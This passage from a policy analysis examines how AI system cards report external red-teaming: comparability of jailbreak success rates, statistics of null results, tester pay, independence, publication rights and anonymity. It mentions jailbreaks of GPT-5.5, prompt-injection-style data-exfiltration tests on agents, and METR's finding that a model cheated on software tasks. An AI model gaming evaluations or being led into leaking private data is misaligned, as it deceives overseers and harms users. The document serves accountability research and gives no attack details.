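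Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and measure it accurately. The testers have to pursue the same kinds of harm under the same conditions, with the same definition of success. Otherwise, the comparison is like judging two cancer treatments by two-year survival on one and three-year survival on the other. The GPT-5.6 card doesn't contain two success rates to compare.

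The biggest problem is that OpenAI describes the private organisations' findings only after the fixes, so readers can't tell whether those organisations found as many universal jailbreaks as UK AISI or just a few minor faults. OpenAI also worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, and a summary of only that work would have sounded nearly as reassuring. The main difference is that readers learn UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, but not what the private organisations expected.

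The tester's name matters here because UK AISI has a public record that gives readers reason to take its prediction about GPT-5.6 seriously. When it tested the previous model, GPT-5.5, it took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version.

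OpenAI could make the comparison much more useful by publishing how many universal jailbreaks each group found before the fixes and how long each jailbreak took to find. It wouldn't need to reveal how the jailbreaks worked.

### When the result is enough

When testers report a failure, what they found matters much more than who they were. If a tester gets working instructions for a weapon out of a model, and someone else can reproduce the result, the model is capable of giving them, and the finding is equally serious whoever the tester was.

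Whether a model has failed can depend on who judges its response. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate each of 1,000 attacks from their dataset. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Software can check whether a stolen password works, but people have to decide whether a joke is hateful. The STAR results suggest that their backgrounds affect that decision.

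The objection is much weaker when testers find nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources. To interpret a null result, a reader needs to know roughly how likely the testers were to find any problem that existed. Their experience is some evidence of this, but sometimes there is better evidence.

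It makes no difference who runs a fixed test with clear marking. Suppose a model answers 299 separate harmful requests without a failure. If its true failure rate on such requests were one in 100, it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). But the result covers only requests like those in the test, and the method doesn't work for rare dangers. Kaur compares a model that fails less than about once in 70,000 tries with one that fails half as often, and calculates that even 100,000 tries without a failure wouldn't halve the odds that the model being tested is the worse one.

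A red team can also show its ability on a model with known weaknesses. If the testers quickly break an older version and then fail against the new one, readers have some reason to trust the null result even without knowing the testers' names or qualifications. HandshakeAI's retests of Muse Spark come close to this, but the testers started from approaches they already had, so their failures are weaker evidence about new attacks.

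A high success rate alone doesn't make a team's failure to break a model strong evidence that the model is safe. Kaur imagines a team that would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 85% of the time. Five failed campaigns by this team would lower the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of about 7.6. A single failure by Kaur's other team, which rarely broke safe models, would lower them by a factor of nine. Developers should therefore report how testers did on several models, including well-protected ones.

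How often testers find each fault can help to estimate how many faults remain. *STADS* (2018) borrows methods for this from ecology, where researchers use them to estimate how many species are undiscovered. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts and find 40 different faults, 10 of which turn up only once. A standard estimate of the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new fault is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. If every fault had turned up many times, the estimate would be close to zero.

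Developers could publish these counts without naming any testers. But the estimate assumes that the same people will make the next attempt, working in the same way. Even if the Anthropic crowd's 38,961 attacks had produced a reassuring estimate, the company's staff would still have found attacks that the crowd had missed.

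## Can a reader judge testers' independence, and can testers be described safely?

Counts of faults can show how thorough a search was, but a reader must also know the terms the testers worked under to judge whether they had a reason to go easy on the developer or keep quiet afterwards. The claim that testers are "independent" is too broad to check, but it can be split into six questions that a developer could answer in a short paragraph.

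| Question | What a system card would need to state |
|---|---|
| Who paid? | The payer, the form of payment (a fee, a bounty, free use of the model or nothing) and whether the amount depended on the findings |
| Who chose the testers? | Who made the choice, and how many of the developer's earlier models the same people or firms had tested |
| Who set the questions? | Which topics, prompts and definitions of success came from the developer |
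| What access did testers have? | The versions and dates, the safeguards in place and any inside information supplied |
| Who may publish? | Whether testers can publish their findings, when, and with whose permission |
| Who reviewed the text? | Whether the developer could change the testers' reports, and whether the testers approved the card's summary of their work |

### Pay

OpenAI didn't say in the GPT-4 card what it had paid its testers or how long they had worked. A month after the release, Murgia (2023) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* that the experts had each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months. Most of those interviewed had earned about $100 an hour.

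At that rate, each tester would have made between $1,000 and $4,000. The hours also give a rough total for the whole team of about 50:

50 testers × 10 hours = 500 hours

50 testers × 40 hours = 2,000 hours

The GPT-5 testers worked more than 9,000 hours in total, at least four times as much as the GPT-4 testers. They averaged about 22 hours each, well within the GPT-4 range, which suggests that OpenAI increased the effort mainly by using more people.

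An hourly rate doesn't reward testers for finding nothing. A few thousand dollars over several months seems unlikely to buy a professor's silence. It could matter more to a doctoral student, and Murgia's interviewees included both.

OpenAI has since published general terms for outside assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company says it offers all of them compensation, though some decline it. Compensation can be direct payment, help with the cost of using the models, or both. OpenAI also says that "no payment is ever contingent on the results".

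These terms are clear, but they don't show which assessors accepted payment. If a system card described an evaluator as unpaid, a reader would also need to know whether the evaluator had received free use of the model, because long tests can be expensive to run.

Pay can depend on results without being a problem, as with Anthropic's bounty for breaking its classifiers. A bonus for finding nothing wrong would be worrying, but OpenAI's rule excludes it.

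However, the rule may not cover red-teamers. OpenAI applies its terms to three kinds of assessor: outside laboratories that run their own evaluations, reviewers of OpenAI's methods, and subject experts who try the model and fill in surveys. It says the experts' work differs from red teaming, and lists red teaming separately among its other work with outsiders. The private organisations that attack its safeguards could therefore have different contracts.

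### Repeat business

OpenAI presents its familiarity with those organisations as a strength. In the GPT-5.6 card, it says that testers who return for several launches learn how it classifies harm, how its safeguards work and how to report problems efficiently, and that they build up a stock of attacks. In the GPT-6 Astra card's appendix on dots, its always-on agents, OpenAI similarly describes the human testers as "deeply familiar with our models and systems".

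This is a good argument, because someone who already knows the safeguards can spend a short engagement attacking them instead of learning about them. The dots testers posed as colleagues and online services and tried to get agents to send private data from an OpenAI email address to an outside one. A newcomer might have needed days to set up anything so realistic.

But a firm that has worked on several launches probably hopes to work on the next one, and launches were frequent in 2026. It might hesitate to report that a model wasn't ready, or to complain publicly if the developer released it anyway. Returning testers may also repeat attacks that worked before and overlook ones a new tester would try.

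The prospect of repeat business may also encourage testers to find faults, because a developer has little reason to rehire a firm that never finds any. It gives testers much less reason to disagree with the developer in public. A reader might therefore trust these firms to look hard, but shouldn't treat their silence as agreement that the model is safe. None of the cards discussed here contains evidence that a firm softened its findings to keep a client.

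To judge the risk, a reader would need to know how many launches each firm had worked on and roughly what share of its income came from the developer. That share is commercially sensitive, but a firm could give a range, such as "less than a tenth".

Some proposals would instead change who pays assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, because charitable money is unpredictable and too scarce to support enough assessors. This would make assessors less dependent on any one developer. But the plan asks the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, to start the fund, so assessors would still depend on the industry as a whole. The online forum post *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* adds that no single funder should be essential to an evaluator and that AI companies should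 have no seats on the evaluator's board. A system card could state in one sentence whether an evaluator meets both conditions.

### Questions and access

Developers often supply the questions too. When outside experts attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI provided some of the prompts and marking schemes. Experts developed other marking schemes, which were then matched to OpenAI's categories of biological risk.

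Developers have sensible reasons to supply the questions, since they know what their policies allow and shared questions make results easier to compare. But a tester who works only from the developer's list can't show that the list is missing something. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a keynote by Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, in which she criticised the standard practice where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Hiring outsiders to attempt the company's questions solves only part of that problem, because the company still writes the tests.

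OpenAI gives some outsiders more freedom. It says outside laboratories use their own methods in open-ended tests, and that biology experts invented their own scenarios for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. For gpt-oss, which anyone can download, it asked outsiders to review its methods instead of repeating its tests, which needed equipment few organisations have. Such reviewers are independent critics, but readers shouldn't count them as people who attacked the model.

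In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI recorded which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. System cards would report red teaming better if they did the same for red-teamers' recommendations, because readers could see where the testers and the developer had disagreed.

Access is harder to describe because developers and researchers don't use the same terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time, and defines three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can send requests and read the answers, and they get minimal background information. At the middle, they get substantial information and can see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.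 At the highest, they have full access to the model's internals, can retrain it, and get comprehensive information.

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says UK AISI had "extensive grey box access", but the access it describes was to the workings of the safeguards. "Grey box" sounds like the middle level of access, yet by the definitions of Charnock and colleagues, this looks more like the lowest level of access to the model itself, combined with a good deal of information. That was probably the right kind of access for testing safeguards, but a reader who saw only the words "grey box" could easily think that UK AISI had looked inside the model.

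Having little time also makes evaluators less independent, because they have to rely more on what the developer tells them. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer access lets evaluators design their own tests, repeat them and correct mistakes. But it also takes up the developer's staff time and can delay a release, so a short test doesn't necessarily mean the developer had something to hide.

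### Permission to publish

OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. They can publish only what the company has approved after reviewing it for confidentiality and accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have all published reports after such a review.

OpenAI has also published excerpts from its contracts, though few readers of a system card will have seen them. One excerpt lets assessors use their work for non-commercial research and publication if they get written permission before revealing confidential information and submit the text for OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The quoted clause doesn't limit OpenAI to the two grounds OpenAI gives for its reviews, so on its wording alone, OpenAI could refuse approval for another reason.

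"Confidential information" includes output from any model version that OpenAI hasn't released to the public by the proposed publication date. An assessor who found a serious danger before launch would therefore need permission to warn anyone outside OpenAI. Assessors often test early versions, and the output of a version that OpenAI never releases could remain confidential after the model launches.

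Another, less restrictive excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on a publicly available version of OpenAI's technology. The excerpts use different names for the parties and seem to come from different agreements. OpenAI calls them illustrative, so a reader can't tell which terms applied to a particular tester.

The first set of terms also makes the agreement itself confidential, so an assessor bound by it couldn't freely tell readers who has to approve its reports. OpenAI could, which is a good reason to put the information in the system card instead of relying on testers to provide it.

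In practice, some unwelcome findings do come out. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks so unusually often that METR didn't consider its main measurement of the model's abilities robust. OpenAI included this in the system card, linked to METR's full report, and suggested a more favorable explanation, that the model had become more persistent and better at following instructions. Readers can compare the two accounts because METR published its own.

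Individual testers have also spoken publicly, including more than a dozen of GPT-4's testers whom Murgia interviewed. Many thought OpenAI had been rigorous, but one said that even later versions showed obvious stereotypes about marginalised groups, and another called for much more robust safety evaluations. These interviews show that at least some testers could criticise the model publicly soon after its release. They don't show what the testers had agreed to, or whether OpenAI had approved the interviews.

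A developer can have good reason to review an outside report, since it can contain mistakes or a working attack. But correcting a fact is very different from approving a conclusion. METR's note on Claude Opus 5.5 made clear who could edit the text and who had the final say.

### A well-known tester and an unchecked fix

Readers learn little from a tester's respected name if they don't know which version the tester saw. For example, UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours, and the jailbreak worked even when the model was carrying out tasks over several turns. But the institute couldn't check the final safeguards, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem.

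OpenAI's evidence about the final version comes from a separate set of "external red-teaming campaigns". It says the launch version blocked every verified, high-severity cybersecurity jailbreak "from these campaigns". In that passage, OpenAI doesn't name the testers or say how many there were. The claim also doesn't cover UK AISI's jailbreak, which came from different testing. OpenAI may well have blocked that one too, but it doesn't say so in either of the two passages on cyber safeguard testing.

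UK AISI, the most recognisable tester, had therefore examined an earlier version, while unnamed testers supplied the evidence about the version people would use. A reader who skimmed the card and saw UK AISI's name could easily think the institute had approved the final safeguards.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The article acknowledged that OpenAI had cited outside testing and that the updated safeguards might be robust, but the criticism is fair because the public knew about that testing only from OpenAI's summary. Blocking known jailbreaks is also easier than withstanding new ones, and UK AISI's failed check might have included a search for new ones.

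About five weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI added in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that UK AISI had used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that carried the same trick from one message to the next. OpenAI could therefore describe in general terms how the attack worked without publishing the trick itself. The card could have been just as specific about the final check by stating the last version each group of testers had attacked and whether anyone had retried UK AISI's jailbreak on the launch version.

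### Standards for independence

The standards and advice published in 2025 and 2026 contain much more about tests than about the independence of the people who run them.

OpenAI's playbook, for example, recommends that evaluation reports explain what claim the test supports, what the tasks involved, which system was tested, how evaluators drew out its abilities, and how they checked for misleading results. The list also includes the budget, meaning the time, computing and number of attempts the model was allowed. It has no item on who the evaluators were, who paid them or who approved their report. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* summarises the same recommendations and also omits these details about the evaluators.

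Industry advice sometimes uses "independence" in a narrow sense. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), outside assessments may "add robust methodological independence", meaning that the assessors bring their own methods. That is valuable, but assessors with their own methods could still depend on the developer for money and permission to publish.

Government guidance hasn't filled the gap. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is written for third-party evaluators. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document covers only automated tests and excludes red teaming, though the network may cover it later. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to explain why they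 developed a test and which risks it addresses. Neither explanation would show a reader whether the evaluator wanted another contract.

Access has received more attention. Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for evaluators to examine what they are testing. They also discuss the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code doesn't define "appropriate" in practical terms, and Charnock and colleagues devised their three access levels partly to make the requirement more specific.

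The definition by Adan and colleagues, which rules out undue influence on evaluators, would be a better starting point for a reporting rule. A developer would still have to turn it into facts that readers can check. Instead of only claiming that the evaluators were free from undue influence, the developer could write "we could comment on the report but not change it", which the evaluators could confirm.

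### What developers have reason to withhold

Developers have good reasons to keep some details about testers private. Someone known for getting weapons advice out of AI models might attract harassment, or interest from people who want that advice. Testers' employers may also not want to be associated with the work.

Some testers are happy to be known. Murgia's article listed 14 of the GPT-4 testers with their institutions and countries, and one of them, a professor of chemical engineering, described using the model to suggest a new nerve agent. Others might reasonably refuse to be named. Developers can respect both choices by naming only people who consent, which may be how OpenAI compiled the GPT-4 and GPT-4o lists. But the consent must be freely given, and an employee of a testing firm might find it hard to refuse an important client, so the default should be to leave names out.

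Personal details need more care than names, because the background that makes a tester useful can also be private. One GPT-4 tester told Murgia that they were queer and had tried hard to make the model recommend conversion therapy. Being queer was clearly relevant to the test, but a developer shouldn't print that beside a tester's name without the tester's consent.

Researchers have described testers in useful detail without naming them. The STAR study published demographic tables for its testers as a group, and *Organization Matters* gives the role, age range, gender and experience of its 17 interviewees. They were between 20 and 35 years old, two were women, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year.

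Even this kind of summary could identify someone. The 17 included only one domain expert, in risk and crisis management, and a colleague who knew that such a person had been interviewed might recognise them. Murgia identified a Nairobi lawyer as "the only African tester" of GPT-4, so if OpenAI had published a table of testers by continent, the entry for Africa would have described one person.

Classified work is a stronger reason for secrecy. A developer may not be allowed to reveal that a particular official tested its model, or what the official knew. It can often still name the institution, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with UK AISI. If the institution is also secret, the developer could say that an unnamed government body tested the model for a broad category of risk. Readers should give that statement less weight than a named evaluation, since they can't check it, but they would know why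 the details are missing. A government institute could also vouch for the confidential details, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest for sensitive test results.

When an attack involves hazardous knowledge, a developer has good reason to hide how it works, but usually not who carried it out. OpenAI developed four scenarios for new biological threats and kept them out of the GPT-5.6 card because they might help an attacker. It showed the material to some trusted outsiders and used their feedback to create six tasks for testing the safeguards. The card gives the number of scenarios and tasks, and reports that the safeguards caught 93.5% of key prompts written by red-teamers attempting the tasks. OpenAI could also have given the number of red-teamers without revealing anything about the threats.

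The Canadian institute makes a similar distinction for evaluations in general. UK AISI summarises its advice as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", which means withholding dangerous datasets and attack details. Under that advice, a developer could disclose how it paid its testers and whether they were allowed to publish.

Expertise is the exception when it is described very narrowly. If a developer reported recruiting three specialists in one obscure toxin, readers could guess which weapon it was worried about and might also identify the specialists.

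Developers also have less respectable reasons for silence. *Organization Matters* notes that organisations have strong incentives not to disclose red-teaming results, which could damage their reputation. A reader can't easily tell this motive from concern for testers' privacy, since both lead developers to leave out the same information. But privacy doesn't explain why developers leave out a sentence such as "we paid hourly fees and had to approve any publication", which identifies nobody.

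### Three specialists and a broader category

Suppose a system card states that the testers included "three coronavirus specialists working in Norway", and that only five people fit the description. Anyone could find the five names in published papers and university staff lists. With no other information, each of them would have a 60% chance of having tested the model:

3 testers ÷ 5 possible people = 60%

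Suppose the card also says that two of the three testers are women. If only two of the five specialists are women, a reader can identify both of them for certain and knows that the third tester is one of the three men. The reader could not have identified anyone for certain from either disclosure alone.

A broader category solves the problem. The developer could write "eleven biologists working in Europe", counting the three specialists with eight other testers. If 50,000 people fit that description, the chance that any one of them was a tester is tiny:

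11 testers ÷ 50,000 possible people = 0.022%

Testers' anonymity depends more on how many people fit the published description than on how many testers there were. Three testers are hard to identify if the description fits 50,000 people, but a group of twelve can all be identified if they are the only people in the world who fit it. A rule such as "never publish a count below five" is therefore useful but not enough.

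The developer also has to check the rest of the card for details that reveal a group it left out. If another table lists eight bacteriologists working in Europe and the remaining biologists are all coronavirus specialists, a reader can work out the size of the missing group by subtraction (11 − 8 = 3). Comparing cards could also reveal a tester's identity. If the count rises from eleven to twelve between two releases and a biologist has just announced a consulting job with the developer, readers may guess who joined.

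With the broader category, readers no longer know that anyone on the team understood coronaviruses. The developer could restore some of that information by writing "eleven biologists working in Europe, with expertise in viruses, bacteria and toxins", without a count for each field. Readers could then see that the team covered viruses, but not how many virologists it had. If that number was important for judging the result, the developer could give it confidentially to a government institute and ask the institute to state whether the team had enough relevant expertise.
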